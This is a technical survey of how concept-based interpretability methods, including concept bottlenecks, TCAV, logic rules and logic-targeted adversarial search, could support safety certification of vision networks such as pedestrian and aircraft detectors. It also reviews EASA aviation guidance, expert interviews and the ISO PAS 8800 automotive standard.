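Over 50 training runs, the classifier with the bottleneck labelled an average of 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, so it made almost three times as many errors. The share of roadwork signs it found was also about two percentage points lower. The best runs of the two models were closer in performance, and the best bottleneck model missed only one roadwork sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect better training to narrow the gap, but a certifier would have to decide whether a readable middle layer justifies the additional errors.

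To find out whether the model works through its concepts, Costa de Araujo and colleagues compared its concepts and answers for 12,630 test pictures. The answer and all the concepts were right on 12,288. On 285, the answer and at least one concept were wrong. On 57, the answer was right although at least one concept was wrong. The answer was never wrong when all the concepts were right, and they take this as evidence that the model is coherent.

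This last result shows only that the second part of the model learned a table with 43 entries. The researchers assigned concepts to each kind of sign rather than to individual pictures, so all roadwork signs have the same list of concepts. Whenever the first part gets that list right, the second part receives the same input and gives the same answer.

The argument depends much more on what "triangular" means in the middle layer. In this collection, concepts occur in fixed combinations. The construction-site symbol always appears on a white triangle with a red border, so the first part of the model could recognise the symbol and output the accompanying concepts without ever detecting a triangle. It would still score very well on the requirement for "triangular". One of the published errors fits this explanation. Given a badly degraded picture of an ice warning, the model got seven concepts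 wrong and output exactly the list for "keep right", as if it had recognised the wrong sign as a whole.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues name correlated concepts as a threat to their results, and they concede that the part that predicts concepts is still a black box. Although the second part of the company's rebuilt detector could not use pavement, the first part could still use it to predict that a leg is present. To test for this, the company would need pictures that separate the correlated features, such as legs on a bare road. It would also have to define its concepts first, which the researchers expect to be considerably harder for pedestrians than for traffic signs.

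### Errors that look like valid signs

The rules for use on the road require a sign to have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. If the concepts break a rule, the system can flag the answer as doubtful. In one example, the model recognised none of the concepts of a priority-road sign and called it "no entry". The prediction broke two rules because it had no main colour and no shape.

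But the rules would catch only one of the three wrong answers that Costa de Araujo and colleagues illustrate. The rules would not catch the missed roadwork sign, because the model detected the white triangle with the red border but not the symbol, and a white triangle with a red border is exactly how a yield sign is described. The ice warning that the model classified as "keep right" also breaks no rule.

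They also propose measuring how severe an error is by counting the wrong concepts. The missed roadwork sign is the error that the system most needs to avoid, but this measure rates it as mild as an error can be because only one concept is wrong. The two signs differ only in that concept, so a single mistake turns one into the other. Engineers who design codes for sending data avoid this problem by making valid messages differ in several places. The designers of a bottleneck could similarly add concepts that separate dangerous signs from harmless ones, such as "has a symbol" and "is empty inside". This would help only if the model didn't get the added concepts wrong at the same time.

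### How extra information leaks through a concept score

A concept bottleneck can also fail in a less visible way, known as leakage. The first part of the model normally produces a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. If the second part receives these scores unrounded, it can use differences in the scores that are unrelated to the concept. Costa de Araujo and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that reported this problem.

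Suppose the company's detector gives "leg" a score of about 0.97 when a person stands on a pavement and about 0.93 when the person stands in the road. The report would show "leg: yes" in both cases. But the second part of the detector could learn to treat scores above 0.95 as a sign of pavement and answer "pedestrian" more readily for those scores. The detector would then rely on pavement, which is not among its concepts. Leakage therefore threatens the property that made the bottleneck attractive, which is that the detector's answers depend only on its listed concepts.

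How engineers train the model probably matters too. If they train both parts together, training rewards the first part for anything that improves the final answer, including hints hidden in the scores. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the first part on the concepts alone and then froze it. They also rounded every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. With three concepts, the second part can then receive only eight combinations of scores, which leaves much less room for hints. Models with unrounded scores had performed best in earlier work, and the researchers think rounding may explain part of their own loss in accuracy.

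Other researchers have tried adding hidden variables to capture information the concepts leave out. Costa de Araujo and colleagues say this also makes the model harder to interpret. The hidden variables would bring back the unlisted concepts in a separate channel, so a certifier would at least know where to look for them.

Rounding may not stop leakage completely, because a pattern of wrong concepts can also carry information. In one picture, the model gave an "end of speed limit" sign a red border that it doesn't have, perhaps because of a dark background, and still named the sign correctly. This could be harmless, since the other concepts were enough to identify the sign. It could also mean that the second part has learned which mistakes the first part tends to make and uses them as clues. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call cases with right answers and wrong concepts particularly worrying.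 There were 57 such pictures, and someone would have to examine them, not just count them, to find out which explanation is correct.

### Rules that connect concepts to the output

Most companies will want to keep the detector they have. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) develops ways to check a finished vision network against common-sense rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". An object detector has no output for eyes, so Schwalbe trained small linear models on its activations to locate them. Her template for a safety argument distinguishes three kinds of error: failure to generalise, lack of robustness, and faulty internal logic. The common-sense rules mainly provide evidence about faulty logic.

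Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" on two widely used detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. For each pixel, let $a$ be the score for a body part (eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle) and $b$ the detector's score for a person. In one version of the method, the strength of the alarm is

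$$M = a(1 - b)$$

If the small models detect a leg with 90% confidence and the detector's confidence in a person is only 20%, the alarm score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the detector's confidence is 95%, the score drops to 0.045. The method needs no labels once the small models exist, so it could run in a moving car.

This use of concepts requires less than subclaim 2, for which the company needed to show that "leg" affects the output. The rule requires only that the network holds the information. An alarm means that information about a leg was present but the detector failed to detect a person from it.

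Schwalbe and colleagues then tested whether alarms coincide with people the detector missed. They counted an image as faulty if missed people filled at least half of some window about the size of a head. The AUROC for identifying faulty images was only about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and at most 0.70 for EfficientDet. For individual pixels, the AUROC was higher, at 0.83 to 0.85.

At one setting for EfficientDet, the monitor caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were right. This is probably not much better than flagging every image, which would catch all the faults with about 58% of the alarms correct. The 58% is an estimate based on a combined score that strongly favours catching faults. Every version of the monitor scored 0.993, which is what flagging every image would score if about 58% of them were faulty. The same calculation for Mask R-CNN gives about 28%,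 which matches the 27.7% that the researchers report.

The monitor is more useful at a stricter setting, where it caught only about 10% of the faulty images but at least 95% of its alarms were right. An engineer who checks the flagged images will waste very little time on false alarms. An alarm scores nearly 0.9 on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure as evidence that a fault exists. The absence of an alarm scores only about 0.05 as evidence that there is no fault, because the monitor also raises no alarm for about nine out of ten faulty images.

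Schwalbe and colleagues also looked at the images that broke the rule most clearly. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people partly covered by an object, and it confused human features with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Engineers can use findings like these to decide which photographs to collect, and anyone can confirm the findings by looking at the images.

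A safety claim based on the monitor would depend on the body-part models working when the detector fails. These models use the detector's own activations, so one weakness can make both fail. If the network responds only weakly to a person in a rain cape, both the person and the body parts may go undetected, and the rule would hold despite the missed person. The body-part models are also rather inaccurate, with overlap with the labelled areas ranging from 0.06 for ankles in EfficientDet to 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that biased concept examples can produce wrong masks, that a broken rule does not always mean an error, and that the method, like any other test, depends on representative test data.

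They also score how well each detector obeys the rule overall, and both scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Such a score means very little by itself, though it could sound impressive if a company quoted it. A rule of the form "if body part, then person" holds automatically wherever there is no body part, and most pixels show sky, walls or road. The researchers use the score to compare detectors, which makes more sense, and Mask R-CNN did better than EfficientDet.

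A second rule, "a person should have a body part", works in the opposite direction and is meant to reveal objects that the detector mistakes for people. For Mask R-CNN, the AUROC was about 0.93, but only 1.6% of the detected people were such mistakes, so many of the alarms were false. The life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus would probably pass this check, because it has all the usual body parts.

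### Searching for violations

Tests on a fixed set of images can reveal only the rule violations that occur on those images. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for new ones by adapting adversarial attacks, which engineers already use to find tiny changes to an image that alter a network's output. An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds as soon as the network no longer outputs "stop sign". The proposed attack targets a rule such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and succeeds when it finds an image in which the network still detects red and an octagon but not a stop sign.

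The rule becomes a formula that a computer can differentiate, so existing attack methods can work on it directly. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case in which the "if" part of the rule is always true. They also prove that adding concepts to the rule never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a success, and one would usually expect the set to shrink. They hope this makes the search more efficient and the resulting images especially useful for retraining.

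These are hypotheses, because the proposal contains no experiments. A smaller target can also be harder to find, so the proof does not show that the search will be faster. A more serious doubt is that an attack may fool the small models that detect "red" and "octagonal" while leaving the network's own reasoning intact, since that may be the easiest way to succeed. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than logic. They suggest attacking the answer, the concepts and the rule separately and comparing the results. Retraining the network may also make the attached concept models useless.

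The company's corresponding search would look for slightly altered street scenes in which "leg" and "head" are still detected but "pedestrian" is not. If a person is still plainly visible in such an image, the company has found a fault, regardless of how the concept models behaved. If the search finds nothing, the company can say only that this attack failed. A stronger claim would need a method that covers every possible small change, and Dankworth and Schwalbe only sketch how their approach might help.

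### What fifteen experts expect

The published safety arguments come from researchers who had chosen to try explanations. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work with both explainable AI and certification. They asked whether explanation methods help to find faults in practice, whether the methods could become part of certification, and what experience the interviewees had had with them. They held 17 interviews between January and March 2024 and used 15, because two interviewees turned out to lack expertise in one of the fields. All the interviewees came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

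Interviewees broadly answered yes to the first question. They described projects in which explanations had revealed errors or biases, helped developers check whether a model was plausible, or improved their understanding of the data. They also described explanations that users found too complex and methods whose results nobody could reproduce.

The interviewees were more reserved about certification. According to the researchers' summary, three expected a low impact, three low to medium, eight medium, and one medium to high. Twelve considered explanations helpful, two of them only under conditions such as clear guidelines. None considered them a complete answer, and almost all doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability. The sceptics put more hope in performance thresholds or in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a certain property. One said that explanations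 would become relevant only when somebody could guarantee their correctness.

Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but assume that the evidence itself is correct. No process exists for checking this, and the problem isn't limited to explanation methods. With a concept-level report, the assumption could be wrong even if the company is honest, because the company may believe that a direction represents "leg" when it partly represents pavement. Fresz and colleagues point out that either the manufacturer would have to vouch for the correctness of the explanation, which is hardly possible at present, or the certifier would need deep knowledge of the methods.

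Another interviewee mentioned two assumptions that help engineers certify ordinary software: that a test on a few well-chosen inputs tells us about all similar inputs, and that a competent programmer does not produce wildly unpredictable errors. Neither holds for a neural network, where it is hard to say which inputs count as similar. The company wanted subclaim 2 to fill this gap, because if the detector relies on body parts, all pictures with visible body parts are similar in the way that matters. The company would be replacing an assumption supported by decades of experience with one it can't yet demonstrate.

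The experts' reasons are more useful than the study's numbers, which come from a small group whom the researchers found through their own contacts. Fresz and colleagues argue that interviewing more people with similar knowledge would add little because opinions had converged. That may be true within this group, but aviation certifiers in another country might disagree with all of them. The questions also covered explanation methods in general, and many of the experiences concerned SHAP, a popular method that scores input features. Several interviewees distrusted it. Concept-based methods came up partly as something already in use and partly as a hope for the future, so the study doesn't assess them specifically.

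### Criticism from assurance specialists

Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to write safety cases, and specialists in safety assurance have objected to how they do it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines this literature. Habli also co-wrote the interpretability pattern and the ventilator case, so at least one of the critics is open to new kinds of evidence.

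Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when the safety case is made. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the product goes out of service. Safety cases for frontier AI are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They fear a return to "paper safety", the field's term for documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

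They also found faults in the arguments themselves. One published template supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence, and leaves out the reasoning that should connect the two. Developers could easily make the same mistake with concept-level findings, for example by supporting the claim "the model does not intend to deceive" with only a report that a deception probe detected none. They would also have to explain why the probe would have detected this kind of deception, which is the hardest part to establish.

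Some researchers would rather not use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the reduced version that AI developers have adopted.

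Experts disagree about how far the older methods can transfer to AI. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases assume a precise specification and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. A company may also build its product on another firm's model, which can change without notice. Feakins and colleagues accept that the technology is new but still consider the basic methods appropriate. The two positions overlap, since Lee and colleagues also want a safety case that developers keep updating. The two groups disagree mainly over how much engineers can decide in advance about a system whose behaviour they have to discover.

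For the pedestrian detector, the criticism suggests doing the concept analysis much earlier, while the company is still collecting photographs. If "pavement" gets a high score at that stage, the company can send a photographer to some roads without pavements. If the company finds the same score just before the certifier arrives, it will be embarrassing and somebody will be tempted to explain it away. After an early analysis, the safety case can record what the company found, which pictures it added, and how many pedestrians the retrained detector misses on roads without pavements.

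## What aviation regulators and standards bodies propose

Feakins and colleagues attribute aircraft safety to careful decisions throughout development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's common civil aviation rules, has been working since 2019 on what those decisions should be when part of an aircraft is a neural network. Its research reports, guidance papers and draft rules allow explanations of a network to be part of the safety argument, but most of that argument has to come from other sources.

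The pedestrian-detector company might have to deal with EASA, which does not certify cars, if it adapts its detector for delivery drones. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad among the concrete uses of AI in aviation. Suppose the new version has to spot people on a landing pad before the drone descends. Its network learned from the company's old photographs, in which nearly everyone stands on a pavement, but many customers have their landing pads on a lawn.

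### Learning assurance

With conventional software, engineers break a system's requirements down into smaller ones until they reach the code. This works badly for a network, whose behaviour comes largely from its data. EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, its term for planned activities showing that a trained model meets its requirements. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a process for this that runs roughly as follows:

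1. Write the requirements, including the conditions in which the system has to work.
2. Collect and label data that match those requirements, with separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the type of network and the measures of success, then train and compare candidates.
4. Evaluate the chosen model on the test set to estimate how often and in what ways it will fail on new data.
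5. Convert the model for the hardware on board and verify that it still performs as well.
6. Check independently that the data were right for the purpose and that the developers used them correctly.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the requirements from the first step.

Cima and colleagues count this process as an explanation of the network. Nobody can make sense of millions of weights, but an expert can review the data, training and statistics and see why the network should perform well. They consider this a stronger explanation than anyone can give of a complex human decision.

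This is an unusual meaning of "explanation". Such an argument gives a certifier reasons to believe that the detector works without showing how. It could succeed even if nobody knew whether the detector relies on body parts or on pavement, which is the subject of subclaim 2. That seems acceptable, because a certifier mainly wants to know how often the drone will land on somebody, and subclaim 2 was only a means of finding that out.

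But the statistics rest on the assumption that the development data and the scenes the drone will meet are independent samples from the same range of conditions. If the company's photographs contain hardly any lawns, a failure rate measured on them is weak evidence of how often the system fails on lawns. Cima and colleagues call an incomplete specification of the operating conditions one of the most common pitfalls in practice. They think explanation methods could help detect it, mainly in step 6.

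### Useful checks without guarantees

*CoDANN II* is a research report by six people from EASA and seven from Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software based on neural networks. They did the work between July 2020 and May 2021, and the 2024 version includes an appendix on graphics processors. According to its disclaimer, the report is not binding advice and creates no expectations about future approvals. Daedalean had an interest in getting such systems certified, but the chapter on explanations is cautious.

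The simplest method it covers is to draw a network's filters, the small grids of weights that slide over a picture. In the first layer, each filter is a tiny colour image. Cima and colleagues show the 32 first-layer filters of an aircraft-detection network before and after training. Noisy patterns in a trained network may mean that it needed more training, but clean patterns do not show that it had enough. Deeper layers are much harder to draw. The fifth layer of AlexNet has 384 filters of 256 slices each, so drawing every slice separately would produce 98,304 pictures of nine pixels each.

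Another method generates a picture that excites some part of the network as strongly as possible:

$$x_0 = \arg\max_x \big(g(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the quantity of interest, such as the network's score for "helicopter", and $R(x)$ is a penalty that keeps the picture $x$ fairly natural. The procedure starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step while the weights stay fixed. If the picture for "helicopter" contained a manufacturer's logo, the engineers would have found a likely fault.

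The problem has many solutions, so different settings can produce quite different pictures. Cima and colleagues note that published examples are usually the easiest to interpret. A company could generate pictures for "person" until one showed legs and no pavement, then put that one in its report.

An engineer can also search existing images for those that most activate part of the network. This avoids strange artificial pictures, but Cima and colleagues point out that ordinary testing should already have revealed any errors found this way. They conclude that drawn filters and generated pictures can serve as sanity checks, which may uncover faulty behaviour but do not guarantee correct behaviour.

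Saliency maps get the longest treatment. Cima and colleagues accept the 2018 finding that some of these maps hardly depend on the trained model, and suggest four conditions for using a saliency method on an aircraft detector:

- The maps should change if the model is untrained.
- They should change if the developers randomise the training data.
- The method should not use the correct answers.
- The maps should have suitable properties on known images, for example being strongest around the objects and weak elsewhere.

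The last condition could do harm. If a network relies on an aircraft's surroundings, a faithful map should highlight them, so a developer who rejects every method that does this will be left with methods that hide the flaw. It is safer to choose the method first, by testing it on networks with known faults, and then apply the condition to the detector. If the map highlights the sky around the aircraft, the developer should suspect the detector rather than the method. The same applies to concept-level methods, since a company could easily keep changing a method's settings until "leg" scored high.

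TCAV appears only in a list of Google's contributions to the field. Cima and colleagues describe it in the text as a way of explaining particular predictions, but their table classifies it as an explanation of the model. The table is more accurate, because a TCAV score summarises a whole class of images. Cima and colleagues do not test TCAV, and for Daedalean's detector they suggest saliency maps, visualisations of activations, generated images and maximally activating images. An applicant could therefore cite the report to show that EASA staff know of TCAV, but not that they recommend it.

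### The traffic cone that became a helicopter

*CoDANN II* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular part that resembles a cone. Cima and colleagues present this as the kind of undesirable relationship between input and output that explanation methods can identify.

They do not show an explanation method identifying the error, though. It is visible in an ordinary screenshot of the detector's output, which shows a box around a cone. Elsewhere in the report they claim only that looking at the network's activations "could have helped" engineers understand why the network consistently made this mistake. The rotor explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis. The network might equally have reacted to a bright object on tarmac, where both traffic cones and parked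 helicopters are found.

This would not be hard to test. An engineer could erase the triangular part from pictures of R66 helicopters and see whether the helicopter score falls, then do the same with an equally large part of the tail. The engineer could also move the cone onto grass. For a concept-level test, the engineer could calculate a TCAV score for "triangle" and the helicopter class. These tests might not be needed, because retraining the network with a few hundred added pictures of cones labelled "no aircraft" may stop the mistake, whatever its cause.

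How much such an error matters depends on what the system does with it. Cima and colleagues assess two versions of the aircraft detector, one that advises a pilot and one that controls the aircraft. The advisory version should switch itself off below 300 feet. If it stays on, traffic on the ground may cause false alerts during take-off or landing. They classify this as a "major" failure because it adds to the crew's workload. For the autonomous version, they classify misleading detections as "catastrophic", since the aircraft might pitch down close to the ground to avoid something that isn't there.

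Missed aircraft can matter even more than false alarms, but Cima and colleagues observe that many explanation methods are designed for detections. A close-up of the object is enough to confirm a detection, whereas it is harder to show that the system was right to report nothing. TCAV may have a small advantage here, because a network that misses a person still computes a score for "person". The drone company can collect pictures of people the detector missed and calculate which concepts would have raised that score. The result would be a guess about the cause that new photographs could test.

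### Checking the data

Cima and colleagues retell a story, which they call folklore, about a network that learned to detect tanks from the time of day. They point out that such a network's data would violate a very simple requirement to cover every time of day both with and without a tank.

The drone company can check its own data in the same way. Suppose it counts people and surfaces in 10,000 photographs (the numbers are invented):

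| | Person | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| Grass | 50 | 4,150 |

A network that predicted "person" whenever it detected pavement would be right on 8,950 of these photographs, or 89.5%. The company can see from the table, without looking inside the network, that it needs more photographs of people on grass. TCAV might show whether the network has learned this shortcut, but the company should take the new photographs either way.

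TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has named, and a company that can name a concept can usually count its examples in the data, which weakens the case for TCAV as a check on data. Concept analysis is more useful when labelling every photograph would be too expensive, since 30 examples may be enough for a CAV. Generated pictures and sparse autoencoders might also reveal something nobody had thought to count.

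A good result from such a count also proves much less than a bad one. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers, so developers have no simple way to compare whole images statistically. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few features. If these features have a different distribution in the training data than in use, the images must differ too, but the images may still differ in some other respect when the distributions match. Concept labels are features of this kind. If only 50 of the company's 4,850 photographs of people show grass and half the landing pads are on lawns, the data are wrong, and they could still be wrong about snow after the company fixes this.

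Cima and colleagues also suggest a stricter way to use explanation methods. The developer starts from the null hypothesis that the model uses its data in a way that does not match the operating conditions, and collects evidence until it can reject that hypothesis. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. The drone company, for example, would have to assume that its network relies on pavement until it had shown otherwise.

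It is also a very demanding standard. At the usual 5% level, a method must give a clean result for at most one in 20 networks that do rely on pavement, so its catch rate has to be at least 95%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to train 59 detectors with the planted flaw and find the flaw in every one of them, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

With 58 detectors, the figure would be just above 0.05. Even then, the calculation would apply only to flaws that resemble the planted ones. Cima and colleagues give no catch rates for the methods they survey, so their description of some of these methods as sanity checks is more realistic. They also warn that applying methods blindly may add nothing to trust in a system, or may create unwarranted confidence.

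### EASA's guidance paper

*CoDANN II* and its predecessor contributed to EASA's official guidance. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which sets objectives for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). The paper is not law, and following it does not guarantee approval. EASA calls the objectives usable but does not regard the paper as definitive or detailed guidance.

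The paper describes two kinds of explainability. "Development and post-ops" explainability belongs to AI assurance, where it follows learning assurance, and is mainly for people who build, assess or investigate a system. "Operational" explainability belongs to human factors and is for the people using the system. Learning assurance takes up about 38 pages, and each kind of explainability about eight. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, but these are consistent with the view in *CoDANN II* that explanations supplement learning assurance.

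The distinction is sensible because different people need different explanations. *CoDANN II* sorts explanations by who receives them, how much time that person has and how much they know. The drone's remote operator may have three seconds to decide whether to stop a landing. A close-up of whatever the detector found is more helpful for that decision than a TCAV score of 0.82. Concept-level findings belong almost entirely on the development side, where an engineer has days to examine them and can run further tests.

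The objectives leave a company to find suitable methods. EASA names anticipated means of compliance where it can, and expects research, certification projects and industry standards to help complete them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, found that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. The drone company therefore has no official list of methods to check for TCAV.

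The paper is not binding, but its contents can become binding for a particular product through special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel features that existing rules do not cover. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects this way. The company would have to meet the conditions set for its detector, and a competitor with a different system might have to meet others.

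### What the drone company could submit

The company should probably present its concept analysis as part of the independent check of its data. It should state who needs the explanation and why, which model and conditions the analysis covers, which controls the analysts ran, and what the company did about the findings. The table shows the credit it might expect. The last column is an inference from *CoDANN II* and EASA's general approach, not an official scale.

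| Submission | Purpose | Likely credit |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that "pavement" matters, new photographs of people on grass, and test results for the retrained detector | Finding and correcting a gap in the data | Substantial, but nearly all of it for the photographs and test results |
| High scores for body parts and none for "pavement", with controls and a measured catch rate | Supporting the claim that the data fit the operating conditions | Some additional confidence, with no reduction in testing |
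| The same scores without tests on grass | Proving that the surface does not matter | None |
| A close-up of each detected person | Helping the operator to check the detector | Credit under human factors, none for the reliability of the network |

The company may also have to justify its analysis software. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, proposes that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Where nobody verifies the output this way and safety-related work depends on it, EASA wants the organisation to qualify the tool, more strictly the greater the risk. It is unclear whether EASA would count a linear probe as an AI-based tool, but it may well count a sparse autoencoder whose features are named by a language model.

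This rule would make it much easier to use an analysis to find faults than to show there are none. If the analysis suggests that a model relies on pavement, the company can test the model on photographs of people on grass. That test verifies the analysis's output, so the analysis tool may not need qualification. But if the analysis finds no reliance on pavement, no similar photograph can verify the result. The company would then have to qualify the tool, which would probably require many experiments with planted flaws, or test the model on so many surfaces that the analysis added little.

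The same conference paper includes questions that EASA suggests authorities ask about an AI system. On assurance, authorities should ask how the developers selected and labelled the data, and how they verified that the model is robust and performs well on new inputs. Explanations come up only in a question about the human role, which also covers alerts, override and training. The list is meant for early discussions and is not exhaustive, but an applicant preparing for it would spend most of the time on data and tests.

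EASA's research has similar priorities. Its MLEAP project, on approving machine-learning applications, studied how to show that a model generalises and is robust, and that its data are complete and representative. Better methods for showing this would help the drone company with its lawn problem more directly than a better CAV would.

*CoDANN II* left open what happens when a developer retrains a network after certification. A concept-level report covers only one set of weights, so the drone company should automate its analysis if it plans to retrain often.

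### Draft rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first formal step from guidance towards rules. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and covers the same two levels of AI as Issue 2. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

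Explainability remains in the framework, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists it among the main elements, with technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. This proposal could have broad effects, since EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications and their means of compliance.

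Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA's description of its recent work in September 2026 listed NPA 2025-07 as still a proposal and did not mention a second one. Waller's slides scheduled the consolidation of guidance and the rulemaking for 2024 to 2027. Until the rules are final, the drone company would have to agree on project-specific requirements with EASA.

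On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper* for comment until 12 August. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA (2026) also added advanced automation (Level 3), where a person may supervise from a distance or be absent. In September, EASA still referred to the document as a proposed issue.

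mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, suggests that the approach to explanations has stayed much the same. By its account, EASA still separates explanations for users from explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators, and still declines to call the paper definitive guidance. EASA also acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. It aims to limit the uncertainty by describing precisely the conditions in which the system may operate.

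The post also describes two ways for applicants to earn credit. If an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A developer could also run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. The drone company could run its detector during thousands of landings while another system made the decisions, then count the people it failed to detect on each surface. Both kinds of credit depend on results in operation, so if the post is accurate, the company would gain more from a month of shadow landings on lawns than from a very thorough concept-level report.

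### The joint industry standard

EASA expects industry to supply some of the missing detail. A joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, is writing a standard for AI in aircraft under the double name ED-324/ARP6983. The group published a statement of concerns about AI in aeronautical systems in 2021. In June 2026, workshop slides in ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) still gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. (ELISA is an open-source project that promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.)

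Once published, ED-324/ARP6983 would still need recognition as an accepted means of compliance before the drone company could rely on it. ED-12C/DO-178C, the standard developers follow for conventional aircraft software, has a separate EASA document covering its use for software assurance. If the new standard only required explanations in general terms, it would help the company little with a concept-level report. It would help much more if it specified the controls an explanation method has to pass, or the catch rate it has to reach, because the company and its certifier could then agree on what counts as a good result before anyone had seen the scores.

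## What automotive and functional-safety standards propose

A pedestrian detector in a car falls under standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In December 2024, ISO added a specification for AI in road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called PAS 8800. It requires a company to argue that its particular system is safe and leaves most of the methods open. A company could therefore use a concept-level report in several parts of that argument, but the report has no guaranteed value in any of them.

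### Faults, and functions that fall short without one

Two older standards cover many of the ways the detector can fail. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a programming error or a damaged memory chip that corrupts the detector's activations. ISO 21448 deals with functions that are insufficient even when nothing is broken, and Simkin (2021) describes this standard as a general framework for arguing that such insufficiencies cause no unreasonable risk. If the chip and the code are fine but the detector misses somebody because the picture contains no pavement, ISO 21448 applies.

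PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. ISO also proposes a model of how insufficiencies in an AI system arise. Developers use it to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) sums up the older fault standard as a check on whether engineers implemented the specified function correctly, and PAS 8800 as a check on whether anyone can trust the AI's decisions. The paper recommends PAS 8800 to other industries as an interim solution, so it might also be useful to the drone company.

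ISO says that detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk are not possible because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The document therefore concentrates on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument". According to ISO's catalogue, it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to specify how many random concepts a TCAV test needs.

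### Explainability in an informative annex

ISO sells the 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview consists mainly of the introduction and a contents list, neither of which mentions explainability or interpretability. The more detailed contents list in a draft from August 2024 includes nine "training safety measures" in an annex on architecture and development, among them "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". Latent features are values inside the network, so the last heading could cover concept-level methods, though it doesn't mention any by name.

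The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Saliency maps and interpretable features take up about a page of the draft. They are listed beside techniques such as data augmentation, which suggests that ISO sees them as aids for engineers training a network rather than as proof that the network is safe.

Other headings may matter more to the company. One clause covers confidence in the tools developers use during the safety life cycle, which presumably include a program that calculates TCAV scores. But ISO gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI, such as a sparse autoencoder whose features a language model has named.

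The ISO draft also contains examples of "assurance claim points", places in a safety argument where the author can attach a separate argument for confidence. It gives one example each for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence. The pedestrian-detector company would need all three kinds, because it assumes that its list of concepts is complete, infers from the scores that the detector relies on body parts, and offers as evidence a report whose "leg" direction may partly represent pavement. Attaching an argument to each point would at least show the certifier where the case is weak.

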